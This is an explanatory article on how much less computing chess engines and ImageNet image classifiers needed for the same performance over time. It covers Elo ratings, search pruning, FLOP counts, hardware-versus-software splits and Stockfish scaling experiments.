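# Runtime Efficiency Gains in Chess Engines and Image Classifiers Before Large Language Models

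## What does it mean for software to need less computing for the same result?

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and picks a move. An image classifier takes a photograph and names what is in it. Both have improved enormously because chipmakers built faster computers and programmers found ways to reach the same result in fewer steps. Only the reduction in steps counts as a gain in software efficiency, and separating it from the hardware gains takes some care because users usually get both at once.

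Chess engines and image classifiers are good places to measure such savings because each field has a public record of scores and people can still run many of the old systems. Researchers have rated chess programs since the 1970s, and since 2010 they have scored classifiers on one shared collection of pictures. Both records were well under way before large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, became dominant.

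The size of the gain depends on the quality of result required, the years compared, and what counts as computing, so a figure like "eighteen times less computing" means little without all three.

### Runtime, training and development compute

Runtime compute, which many papers call inference compute, is the computing a system does each time someone uses it, per move for an engine and per image for a classifier. Training compute is the computing a developer uses once, before anyone uses the system, to fit the parameters of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). Development compute is all the computing used to produce the finished system, including training, test games, tuning and abandoned designs.

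A chess engine of the 1990s used almost no compute for training. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* divides such a program into parts that generate legal moves, score positions, and search ahead. People wrote the scoring rules by hand from chess knowledge. A pawn was worth 100 points, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500, and a queen 850 to 1,000, with corrections for things like an exposed king or a badly placed pawn. Programmers chose these factors themselves and only later set the weights by massive testing, which added to development compute.

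Chess engines spent their runtime compute on search. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, each of which allows 30 to 40 replies, so the number of positions becomes very large within a few moves. An old technique, alpha-beta search, skips lines of play that cannot affect the final choice. By Regan's figures, it leaves the work growing about sixfold for each extra half-move of depth. Later techniques, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, bring the growth below twofold. On the same chip, looking ten half-moves ahead means searching roughly 60 million positions at sixfold growth, but only about a thousand at twofold growth. However, the thinner search can overlook a checkmate that the fuller one would find, so two engines that search to the same depth do not necessarily play equally well, and a fair comparison has to look at how well they play.

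An image classifier does its heavy computing during training, before its first use. The standard example is AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes its 60 million parameters, fitted to 1.3 million labelled pictures. Training took between five and six days on two graphics chips. Classifying one picture afterwards takes well under a billion multiplications, which a modern phone can do easily.

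Development can take far more computing than both. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's 2018 survey of how much computing well-known systems used, includes a program that searched for good network designs by training 12,800 candidates. OpenAI estimates that the search took about four thousand times as much computing as AlexNet's training run. Published training figures usually cover only the final training run, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes to mean the run that directly produced the released version. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the main study of the computing used to train classifiers, lists the omission of development computing among its limitations. This omission can overstate efficiency gains, because automated design search adds computing outside the final run, or understate them, because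 some techniques make networks less sensitive to their settings and so save trial runs.

### Holding performance fixed

A newer system often performs better than the one it replaces but also uses more computing, so directly comparing how much computing they use doesn't show which is more efficient. Computer scientists can compare sorting programs by counting steps, because the programs all produce the same sorted list. Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to neural networks by comparing systems at the same level of performance. The efficiency gain is the amount of computing the old system needs to reach that level divided by the amount the new system needs.

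The alternative is to report improvements in the score, as most papers on image classification did. These gains are hard to add up. Raising accuracy from 89% to 94% removes a little under half of the errors, but the same five-point gain from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all of them. The scores also don't include how much computing was used.

Chess suits the fixed-performance method well because an engine can play with any amount of thinking time. One can reduce the new engine's thinking time until it plays only as well as the old one, then measure how much less computing it uses. A trained classifier does the same amount of computing for every picture of a given size, so one has to find a smaller network whose accuracy is close to the old one's, and the match is rarely exact.

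The method can measure gains only after some system has reached the chosen level. It counts whatever AlexNet itself contributed over its predecessors as zero, so measured gains are likely to understate total progress. Hernandez and Brown think the unmeasured part is probably larger than the measured part. As an example, they guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing network to the strength of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top human players, could easily have taken a thousand times more computing than AlphaGo's better methods required.

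### Elo: a fixed level in chess

For chess, the level of performance is a rating on the Elo scale, which chess federations designed for human players. The scale rests on one rule: the gap between two ratings predicts the share of points the stronger player will score, with a win worth one point and a draw half. If the stronger player leads by x rating points, the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

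A rating gap of zero gives an expected score of 50%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points just under 76%, and 400 points 91%, or odds of ten to one. Engine testers mostly use the formula in reverse. They play two programs against each other many times, take the stronger one's share s of the points, and compute the gap as 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a single rating needs a reference point. Among humans, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master and 2500 is required for a grandmaster, while world champion Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. Engines are now rated far above 3000, but they earn those ratings mostly against other engines, and Regan points out that such games do not connect to the human system.

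Draws also make Elo gaps harder to interpret among the strongest engines. If an engine could draw half of its games against any opponent, even a perfect player would score at most 75% against it, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 190 points. Regan takes this as a reason to expect a ceiling on chess ratings, possibly a near one. Two engines close to such a ceiling may differ little in Elo but greatly in the computing they need.

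### ImageNet: a fixed level in image classification

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs in some 21,800 categories. The yearly contest that its makers ran on a subset of these photographs is useful for measuring progress because every team learned from the same pictures and faced the same test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of the subset, which stayed the same from 2012: 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for checking progress, and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers kept secret.

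Each photograph has one correct label even if it shows several things, so the contest used top-5 accuracy. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains that this measure counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the classifier's five most confident guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess and is much stricter. On the 2010 test pictures, AlexNet's top-5 error was 18.9% and its top-1 error was 39.7%.

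In the efficiency literature, "AlexNet-level accuracy" means 79.1% top-5 accuracy. This is lower than the 83.6% that AlexNet's winning entry achieved in 2012, because the figure comes from the open-source copy of the network that Hernandez and Brown used as their baseline. By 2017 the winning error had fallen from 16.4% to 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers retired the classification contest. AlexNet's level had by then become easy to reach, and the interesting question was how little computing a network needed to reach it.

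### Counting the cost, and the doubling time

The usual unit of computation for neural networks is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Most of the work in a network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Some researchers count this pair of steps as one operation, and others count it as two, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* does. Dividing an old FLOP count by a new one gives the same ratio under either convention, but the ratio will be wrong if the two counts come from papers that use different conventions.

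Chess programmers more often count nodes per move, the number of positions an engine examines before choosing a move. The work per node varies between engines, and an engine that evaluates more factors in each position examines fewer positions per second. Timing both engines on the same machine avoids this problem, but the result depends on the machine.

With a level and a unit in hand, one can work out a rate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *ShuffleNet*, designed a network for phones and drones. AlexNet needs 720 million operations per picture and has a top-1 error of 42.8%. The small version of ShuffleNet needs about 40 million and has an error between 41.6% and 43.2%, depending on the variant. Division gives an 18-fold gain. In OpenAI's public list of efficiency records, AlexNet dates from June 2012 and ShuffleNet from July 2017, which makes 61 months. The doubling time is the period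 divided by the number of doublings in it:

doubling time = period / log₂(gain) = 61 / log₂(18) = 61 / 4.17 = 14.6 months

An 18-fold gain is slightly more than four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16), and four doublings in five years is about one every 15 months. This is an average between two endpoints, so it doesn't show whether progress was steady. It also depends on how computing is measured. When Zhang and colleagues timed the networks on a phone chip, ShuffleNet was only about 13 times faster than AlexNet, because a count of operations leaves out the time spent fetching data from memory. A 13-fold gain over the same 61 months is one doubling every 16.5 months.

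### What training costs

The cost of training a classifier follows from the cost of running it. During training the network works through the whole set of pictures many times, and one complete pass is an epoch. So

training compute = 3 × operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

The factor of 3 covers both passes of training. The forward pass computes the network's guess, and the backward pass works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Epoch AI treats the factor as a rule of thumb that holds reasonably well in practice.

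Hernandez and Brown estimate that training AlexNet took about 266 million billion operations, enough to classify some 350 million photographs. They multiply 0.77 billion operations per image by 1.28 million images and 90 epochs, then triple the result to include the backward pass. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the same training run is 470 million billion, mostly because it counts each multiplication and addition separately. Multiplying the speed of the two chips by five and a half days, and assuming they were busy a third of the time, gives 500 million billion.

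The contest fixed the number of training images, so a designer could reduce training compute only by using fewer operations per image or fewer epochs. A network that uses fewer operations in its forward pass takes less computing to run and, other things equal, proportionally less to train. Training for fewer epochs does not reduce the computing needed to run the trained network.

The computing needed to train a network can fall while the computing needed to run it rises. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google, needs 2 billion operations to classify an image, compared with AlexNet's 0.77 billion. But in Hernandez and Brown's runs, it reached AlexNet-level accuracy after 8 epochs, while AlexNet took 90. GoogLeNet therefore needed 4.3 times less computing to train, but 2.6 times as much to classify each image.

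Forecasters of AI progress, including those who build takeoff models (projections of how fast AI would advance once it does much of its own research), need to know whether training compute or runtime compute fell. Halving runtime compute lets the same machines run twice as many copies of a system, while reducing training compute lets a developer build a more capable system on the same budget. Hernandez and Brown measured training compute because they cared more about what could be built than about what it cost to run.

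## How much of the rise in chess ratings came from software?

In 1984 the best chess computer on the main Swedish rating list was a dedicated machine with a 4 MHz processor and a rating of 1631. Thirty years later the leader was Komodo, a program running on a four-core PC, at 3295. The 1,664-point rise came from both much better engines and much faster machines. Most attempts to separate the two estimate how many points the faster machines added and attribute the rest to software. Estimates of software's share range from under a third to about 70%.

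### How an engine spends its computing

An engine picks a move by assuming that both sides will play their best. It works through its own legal moves, the replies to each, and so on, to a depth measured in plies (one ply is one side's move). At the end of each line it scores the position with its evaluation, the rules that turn a position into a number. Then it works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

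Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as a full search with less work. If the engine's first candidate move leads to a score of 3, and the opponent has a reply that holds the second to 2, the second can't be worth more than 2. The engine drops it without looking at the opponent's other replies. The saving depends on trying good moves early. With ideal ordering, as Regan explains, the work falls to roughly the square root of what a full search needs. The square root of 35 is about 6, which explains the sixfold growth per ply. Engines get near this ideal by searching to one ply, then two, then three, using each round to order the moves for the next.

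Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and a hash table saves the engine from analysing it twice. The programmer assigns a random 64-bit number to every combination of piece and square. The engine combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into a key, which it uses to choose where in memory to store the result. A move changes only a few squares, so updating the key takes a few steps. If the engine reaches the position again and the stored search went deep enough, it reuses the result instead of searching the position again.

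Later gains came from pruning that can change the result of the search. With late move reductions, an engine searches unpromising moves less deeply. With the null move, it lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if its position still looks good after a shallow search, it abandons the line as already won. Engines also extend some lines, such as a series of captures, until the position is quiet enough to score. In the forum thread *Some fun with Komodo 8*, a tester reported that Komodo 8, from 2014, examined about 64,000 positions on average to reach ten plies, while Shredder 6, from 2002, examined about 2.3 million. The two played about equally well at that depth.

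In an early 2009 forum thread titled *Hardware vs Software*, one programmer calculated that search growth per ply had fallen from about fourfold to twofold since the early 1990s, a million-fold saving over 20 plies. Uri Blass objected that the figure proves nothing because it does not account for the weaker play of heavily pruned searches at equal depth.

Evaluation matters too. A programmer who removed all chess knowledge except piece values from his engine, Telepath, reported a drop of about 500 rating points. Speed also matters. Modern engines store the board as bitboards, 64-bit numbers with one bit per square, and a 64-bit processor can compute a rook's moves from them in a few instructions. Programmers had discussed bitboards since the late 1950s, but the technique gave a decisive advantage only once they had 64-bit processors.

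### Two kinds of rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against one another on standard machines at tournament speed. Its December 2014 list, which Dann Corbit posted in the forum thread *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, covers 135,221 games among 342 combinations of program and machine. The year-end leaders ran on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1995 and 1996, on a 1,200 MHz Athlon from 2001 to 2007, and on a four-core 2.4 GHz Q6600 from 2008 to 2014.

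Testers for the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) set the thinking time so that every engine gets the equivalent of 40 moves in 40 minutes on a 2.4 GHz Athlon. Rating differences between engines using the same number of processors therefore come from software.

The leaders of the SSDF rating list gained 55 points a year from 1984 to 2014. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found gains of about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007 and cited a 1994 estimate of roughly 40 a year since 1960.

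The largest departure from this trend came in 2008, when the SSDF leader's rating jumped from 2935 to 3238. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which takes its ratings from Wikipedia without checking them, treats the rise from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and counts the 2008 jump as about four years of progress at once. The SSDF switched to the Q6600 that year, but the new hardware probably doesn't explain the whole jump. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and Grace points out that CCRL and a third list, CEGT, also rose sharply without changing hardware.

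The 2014 list can be used to divide the jump between software and hardware, because the SSDF also tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon. It scored 3073 there, 153 points above the previous leader on the same machine. Moving it to the Q6600 added another 121 points. So a little over half of the jump came from software, though the Athlon rating has a margin of error of about 40 points either way.

The same calculation can be done for the whole period from 2001 to 2014. Software raised the leader's rating by 206 points in six years on the Athlon. Deep Rybka 3 then added 153, and software added another 101 in six more years on the Q6600. In total, software added 460 points in 13 years, or about 35 a year, while the single change of machine added 121. Hardware's contribution looks small here mainly because the SSDF changed machines only once in those years, while anyone buying a new computer could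 have upgraded several times.

### Subtracting the hardware

To find what software contributed over a longer period, one can estimate the part due to hardware and subtract it. If a rating rose by R points while machines became H times faster, and each doubling of speed is worth e points, then

software's contribution = R − e × log₂(H)

A poster in Constance's thread applied this to a good chess computer of about 1990, which ran at 12 MHz and played at around 2200. For e, the rating gain from each doubling of speed, he used 50 to 70 points, a range he attributed to the chess master David Levy. Going from 12 to 1,600 MHz takes about seven doublings, worth 350 to 490 points, so faster hardware alone would bring the old program to the low 2600s. He put the best modern programs about 600 points above that and concluded that software had contributed slightly more than hardware.

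But clock speed is a poor proxy for H. Robert Hyatt, author of the engines Cray Blitz and Crafty, reported in another thread that a single processor core of the late 2000s ran Crafty 250 times faster than a 90 MHz Pentium, far more than the rise in clock speed. Using his figure would attribute more of the rise in ratings to hardware and less to software.

Grace looked for evidence on e, the number of rating points gained per doubling of speed. One of her sources estimated that a sixfold increase in speed lets an engine search one ply deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his engine Belle against each other and found that each extra ply added about 200 points at ratings between 1400 and 2000. Together these figures imply about 77 points per doubling, but Thompson's gains shrank above 2000. For recent engines, Grace gives 30 to 60 points per doubling of processors and about 30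 for the move from 32-bit to 64-bit software. She also cites forum folklore that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. The SSDF's 2008 upgrade doubled the speed, quadrupled the cores and moved to 64 bits, and the average program gained 120 points. The folklore values would predict about 170.

Grace concluded that the estimates were "very noisy" but consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress in chess. She doubted that recent rates of software progress would hold over longer periods, because nearly all the gain since 2006 had come in a single jump in 2008. She was also wary of the rating lists themselves, since the top CEGT engines all lost around 200 points at once in 2012, presumably because the testers had changed their method. In *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), AI Impacts repeated, "with low confidence", her conclusion that software contributed 50% to 100% as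 much as hardware across all the fields she studied.

Another way to estimate e is to compare engines that appear on the 2014 SSDF list under the same version name on two machines. The table counts doubling either the clock speed or the number of cores as one doubling.

| Change of machine | Engines | Average gain | Doublings | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MHz 68020 to 36 MHz 68030 | 3 | 93 | 1.6 | 59 |
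| 90 MHz Pentium to 200 MHz Pentium MMX | 5 | 80 | 1.2 | 69 |
| 450 MHz K6-2 to 1,200 MHz Athlon | 13 | 90 | 1.4 | 63 |
| 1,200 MHz Athlon to four-core 2.4 GHz Q6600 | 5 | 118 | 3.0 | 39 |

The first three values are close together, and the drop comes at the four-core machine. Part of the drop comes from the extra cores, which help a chess search less than a faster single core does. But the SSDF's list of July 2020 suggests the gains kept shrinking. Two engines gained only 19 and 28 points when they moved from the Q6600 to a 3.6 GHz chip with twice as many cores, and the margins of error on those ratings are as large as the gains. All these values are probably too high, because newer chips also do more work per clock tick.

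### Hyatt's test of Crafty

Hyatt ran the most careful test by an engine author in 2010. In the thread *Final results*, he compared Crafty 23.4, his best version at the time, with Crafty 10.18 from 1995. Both played on the same modern computers, against the same opponents, from the same starting positions and with the same thinking time. Each run had 30,000 games. The new version averaged a rating of 2850 and the old one 2490, so software had added 360 points.

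For hardware, he compared the 90 MHz Pentium, on which the old Crafty examined 20,000 positions a second, with a six-core Intel i7, on which it examined 30 million. Because the cores duplicate some work, he counted the six as 4.5, which gives 22.5 million useful positions a second. That is a little over 1,000 times the old speed, or ten doublings. To estimate the effect of each doubling, he gave the old Crafty half its normal time, and its rating fell by 76 points. Halving the time again lowered it by another 88. He settled on 80 points per doubling, or 800 points in total, and concluded that hardware had contributed about two thirds of the gain and software one third. Blogs such as VandeWettering (2014), *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, brought that split to a wider audience.

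Hyatt doubted both the 360 points credited to software and the 800 credited to hardware, but he thought the ratio would hold. His critics mostly attacked the ratio. Crafty was among the best programs in the mid-1990s, and two versions of it finished third and fourth in a 1996 championship. By 2010 it was some 300 points behind the leader, Rybka, on the rating lists, or about 200 by Hyatt's reckoning, so its progress understates that of the field. Adding 200 to 300 points to the software gain raises software's share of the total to between 41% and 45%. Hyatt accepted that this was possible and noted that hardware would still have contributed more.

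Another programmer, posting as Don, had already used Hyatt's interim results to reach the opposite conclusion in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*. He added 300 points for Rybka's lead to Crafty's 377-point gain and assumed that each doubling of hardware speed was worth 60 points. Matching the total of 677 points would take 11.3 doublings, or a machine about 2,500 times faster, while Hyatt's estimate of the hardware gain at that stage was 1,500 times. The two men largely agreed on the measurements and disagreed mainly about whether a doubling is worth 60 or 80 points and whether Rybka's lead counts.

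They also disagreed about which computers to compare. Don objected that much faster machines than a 90 MHz Pentium existed in 1995. Hyatt replied that if the fastest machine was the standard, he could choose a Cray supercomputer from that year and find no hardware progress. He had used the type of machine that most chess programmers owned.

Together, Hyatt's two estimates imply that Crafty on the best PC of 2010 was about 1,160 points stronger than Crafty on a 1995 PC. One reader asked how such a weak program could have beaten grandmasters online in 1995. Hyatt answered that those were fast games, at which computers did better, and that the true range was probably narrower. The SSDF's year-end leader rose by only 921 points between 1995 and 2010, and Crafty had lost some 300 points relative to the leaders by then, which would put its own rise nearer 600. Even allowing for the SSDF's slower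 2010 machine, 1,160 looks much too high. Hyatt expected the hardware and software estimates to shrink in proportion, but most of the excess probably comes from the hardware estimate, because he measured the software gap directly and extrapolated the 800 points for hardware from two measured doublings to ten.

### Old engines against new ones

Direct matches give software a larger share. In the thread *harware vs software advances*, Kai Laskos played Houdini 1.5a against Deep Shredder 9, which he rated slightly above the best engine of 2002. Both ran on the same machine with a twentieth of a second per move, to imitate a normal game on a computer 12 to 14 years older. Houdini scored 95.9% over 3,200 games, a lead of 546 points. Laskos concluded that software had added about 60 points a year and hardware about 35. Others objected that nobody had rewritten or recompiled the old engine for modern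 chips. He accepted that doing so might make it 80% faster and lowered his software estimate to 55 points a year, plus or minus 10.

The 2009 argument had produced a similar split. One poster put Rybka 622 points ahead of Fritz 5, the top engine of December 1998, on equal hardware. Participants estimated that hardware had become 75 to 200 times faster over those ten years. At 75 points per doubling, that is worth 470 to 570 points, so software comes out slightly ahead on either estimate. Hyatt rejected the 622-point figure because he thought Fritz 5 had played too few recent games for its rating to be comparable.

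In 2014 Albert Silver, a writer for the chess software company ChessBase, tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, that engines owed all their progress to faster computers. *Komodo 8* (2014) describes his match between that engine, running on a 2013 smartphone, and Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, running on a quad-core i7. Komodo took about 50 times longer on the phone than on the i7 to search 20 plies from the starting position. The engines played three openings with each colour, at 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. Komodo won four games and drew two.

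The match had only six games, Silver entered the moves by hand, and ChessBase sells Komodo. Still, the result fits the rating lists. Silver gives single-core ratings of 3232 for Komodo 8 and 2770 for Deep Shredder 10, a gap of 462 points. Komodo's 50-fold speed handicap is 5.6 doublings, worth about 340 rating points at 60 per doubling. That leaves Komodo about 120 rating points ahead, which predicts a score of about four out of six. It scored five.

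Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, emphasize hardware. They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the performance improvements in five fields, including chess and Go. That range covers all five fields, so it doesn't settle the share for chess. Software improved over the same years as hardware, so a statistical comparison over time will tend to count some of the gains from software as gains from computing power.

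### Where the subtraction breaks down

The subtraction treats e as a constant, but e falls as engines get stronger. Using a value from the 1990s for recent doublings therefore overstates hardware's contribution, while using a recent value for the 1990s understates it. Over ten doublings, the difference between 60 and 80 points per doubling adds up to 200 points, more than half of the software gain that Hyatt measured.

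The measured gain also depends on which opponents an engine plays. Stockfish, a free engine, improved by 631 points between version 3 in 2013 and version 13 in 2021 when the versions played each other, but by only 379 on CCRL, where they faced many different engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which reports both figures, estimates that a good home computer became about eight times faster over those years and that this speed-up would close 189 points of the gap between the versions. Faster hardware would therefore explain 50% of the progress on the CCRL scale and 30% on the self-play scale. Laskos's test and Silver's match each used only two engines, so their gaps may be similarly inflated.

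The hardest problem is that some software is good only because machines became fast. Don argued in 2009 that null moves and late move reductions need a deep search before they pay off, and that large hash tables had to wait for cheap memory. A poster called Miguel replied that the credit belonged to neither hardware nor software, because the effect was "synergistic". Blass disagreed with Don about the pruning, saying it works at any speed. Laskos's very short games partly support Blass, since modern software kept a lead of more than 500 points in them. Hyatt expected the gap between his two versions of Crafty to be smaller on a 1995 Pentium than on the modern machines he had used, but he didn't publish the result of such a test.

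If he was right, the software gain has no single value. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes measuring it with two amounts of computing. A test with the amount the old engine's programmers designed it for picks up only improvements that would have been useful at the time. A test with a modern amount also picks up the work programmers did to exploit faster machines. Most published comparisons use an amount between the two, so the share they give to software depends partly on the tester's computer.

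## How much less computing does a newer chess engine need to match an older one?

In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who would run two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer from its own time, and the tester cuts the new engine's computing until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the tester raises the old engine's computing until it catches up. Both matches measure how much less computing the new engine needs for equal play, the first at the old level of play and the second at the modern level.

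*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* uses two hypothetical results to show how widely the answers could differ. The new engine might beat the old one with 1% of the old hardware's computing power, a 100-fold gain. The old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware's computing power to compete. Only the second figure includes adaptation to bigger computers. Christiano noted that the first could understate progress if programmers had stopped caring about play on slow machines.

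He wanted the new engine to get only as much memory as the old machine had, because modern engines store far more positions. He also wanted testers to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them took more computing than the old engine's developers had available. Otherwise testers would mistake gains from development compute for better programming. They should check the result with a third engine, since the result between two engines can be atypical. For the old engine he suggested Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Each experiment since then has covered only part of this design.

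### Stockfish 8 on less and less computing

The most detailed measurements come from hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. He wanted to know how long computers had been fast enough to beat the world champion before anyone had software good enough to do it, a situation he calls a hardware overhang. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he measured how the rating of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, fell as he reduced its computing.

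He started from the CCRL list, where Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon at 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds per move. The engine examines about 777,000 nodes a second on this processor, so the rating corresponds to 17.5 million nodes per move. A faster computer can examine that many nodes in less time. One that examines about ten times as many nodes a second needs 2.24 seconds per move.

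He then matched Stockfish 8 against a copy of itself with half the time and subtracted the difference in rating. He matched that copy against one with half its time, and so on. Each match had 100 games in the first half of the experiment and 1,000 in the second.

| Thousand nodes per move | Elo | Points lost by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
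| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68.3 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34.1 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17.1 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

Cutting the computing about 4,000-fold lowered the rating by 1,399 points, an average of 117 per halving, but few of the rows are near that average. The first four halvings together lowered it by 97 points, and the last one alone lowered it by 335. Stockfish 8 gains about 70 points per doubling, the figure chess programmers often assume, only in a narrow range around half a million nodes per move.

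The rating loss measured at each step is imprecise, because a 100-game match between nearly equal opponents has a margin of error of about 30 to 50 points either way, which is larger than most of the losses at the top of the table. Each copy played only its nearest neighbour, and matches between versions of one engine exaggerate rating gaps, so the ratings at the bottom are probably too low.

The overall pattern still holds, however. In a separate series of Stockfish matches, reported in the forum thread *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, doubling from 800 to 1,600 nodes gained 404 points, while doubling from 25,600 to 51,200 gained 201. Below 800 nodes the gain shrank again, to 188 and then 111 points. Houdini 3, an engine from 2012, also gained less from each doubling as its computing grew, but its gain dropped below 70 points only above 4 million nodes per move, compared with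 about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

Draws explain part of the flattening. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair, another tester, reported that the gain per doubling shrinks much less as play improves if he leaves out draws. For example, if an engine with twice the computing wins 7 games out of 100, loses 3 and draws 90, it scores 52%, which is a 14-point lead under the Elo formula. In the ten decisive games alone, it scores 70%, a 147-point lead.

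The flattening makes estimates of computing more sensitive to errors in ratings. A 30-point error changes the estimate more than fourfold when a doubling of computing is worth 14 points, but by about 11% when it is worth 200.

### What it takes to play like Kasparov

In 2020 hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Garry Kasparov's level, about 2850, on a 100 MHz 486 processor. Such machines were available in 1994, three years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He estimated the engine's speed on old machines from their MIPS ratings, a general measure of instructions per second. In 2021 he instead used speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish 8 on old processors, and the date when suitable hardware was available moved to about 1997. The best PC engines of the day reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so he put the overhang, the time between suitable hardware and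 engines that strong, at ten years at most.

The date depends a lot on the time allowed per move. Interpolation in the table puts Stockfish 8 at 2850 with about 83,000 nodes per move. In his list of old machines, it searches 1,000 nodes a second on a 33 MHz 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. At three minutes per move, the usual pace of a championship game, it needs only 460 nodes a second, which the 1989 machine could manage. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace behind the CCRL rating, it needs 3,700, which PCs reached around 1993. A date of 1997 fits a pace of roughly three seconds per move.

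No single pace is clearly right, because the 3302 rating comes from games against other engines at 22.5 seconds per move, while Kasparov earned his against people at a slower pace. Stockfish also has to be adapted to run on a 386, and hippke expected that careful programmers could make it faster there, perhaps by a factor of a few, which would move the date even earlier.

Later versions need about the same small amount of computing, or less. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, hobby programmer Marco Meloni tested Stockfish 13 against Fruit 2.2.1, which the SSDF had rated at 2830 on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. His PC was about six times faster, so he gave Fruit 19 minutes for 40 moves instead of 120. Stockfish 13 beat it with fewer than 100,000 nodes per move, and fewer than 1,000 were enough against a good club player.

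In 2025 a player posting as EvilNalu looked for a computer slow enough to make Stockfish 17.1, then the latest version, an even match for top humans. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* describes his test. The slowest machine he owned that could run the program was a Raspberry Pi Zero W, which searched 2,200 nodes a second. Even at that speed, Stockfish 17.1 easily beat Fritz Bahrain, the engine that drew a match with world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. He then slowed the Pi to 1,600 nodes a second and gave Stockfish 17.1 less time. He used Stockfish 1.0 as a stand-in for a human rated about 2850 because it had done slightly better than Fritz in a 100-game match.

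Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points out of 100 with a thirtieth of its opponent's time and 59.5 with a fifteenth. These settings correspond to classical games on a computer that examines about 50 and 100 nodes a second, respectively, so an even match would take somewhere near 75 nodes a second. In a 60-move game at these settings, Stockfish 17.1 examines about 8,000 to 16,000 nodes per move, compared with 83,000 for Stockfish 8. The human rating is the weak part of the comparison because it rests on Kramnik's drawn match and a blitz match between two programs.

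Deep Blue used vastly more. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, puts the speed of each of its special-purpose chips at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. With 480 chips the machine could in principle examine about a billion positions a second, and the usual figure for its average speed is 200 million. Meloni's article gives this as the number per move, but 480 chips would get through that many in a fraction of a second. At three minutes per move the count is

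200 million × 180 seconds = 36 billion positions per move

Dividing by 83,000 gives a ratio of more than 400,000. Hsu still expected the next advance to come from chips. He thought a redesigned chip that examined 30 million positions a second might let a desktop PC beat the world champion. According to the table, Stockfish 8 can do this by examining 460 positions a second, with the same time per move.

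The 400,000-fold ratio overstates the saving in computing, because Stockfish's programmers added work at each node to decide which lines to skip. Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 nodes a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, while Crafty, by Hyatt's figure, examined 20,000 on a 90 MHz one. Allowing for clock speed, Stockfish 8 takes nearly three times as long per node. EvilNalu found that Stockfish 17.1 examines only about 35% as many nodes a second as Stockfish 6 on his machines.

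Deep Blue's nodes are even harder to compare. Its chips evaluated positions in purpose-built circuits, so there is no ordinary processor time to compare with Stockfish's. Hundreds of chips searching at once also duplicate some of each other's work. Deep Blue's strength is uncertain too, since it played Kasparov only a handful of games and hippke called his 2900 marker for it "a bit arbitrary". The 400,000 figure reflects how much more selectively modern engines search, but it's a poor measure of computing saved.

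### Eight years of Stockfish

Comparing two versions of one program is cleaner. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke increased the thinking time of Stockfish 3, from 2013, until it matched Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much time, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Efficiency therefore doubled five times in eight years, or about once every 19 months.

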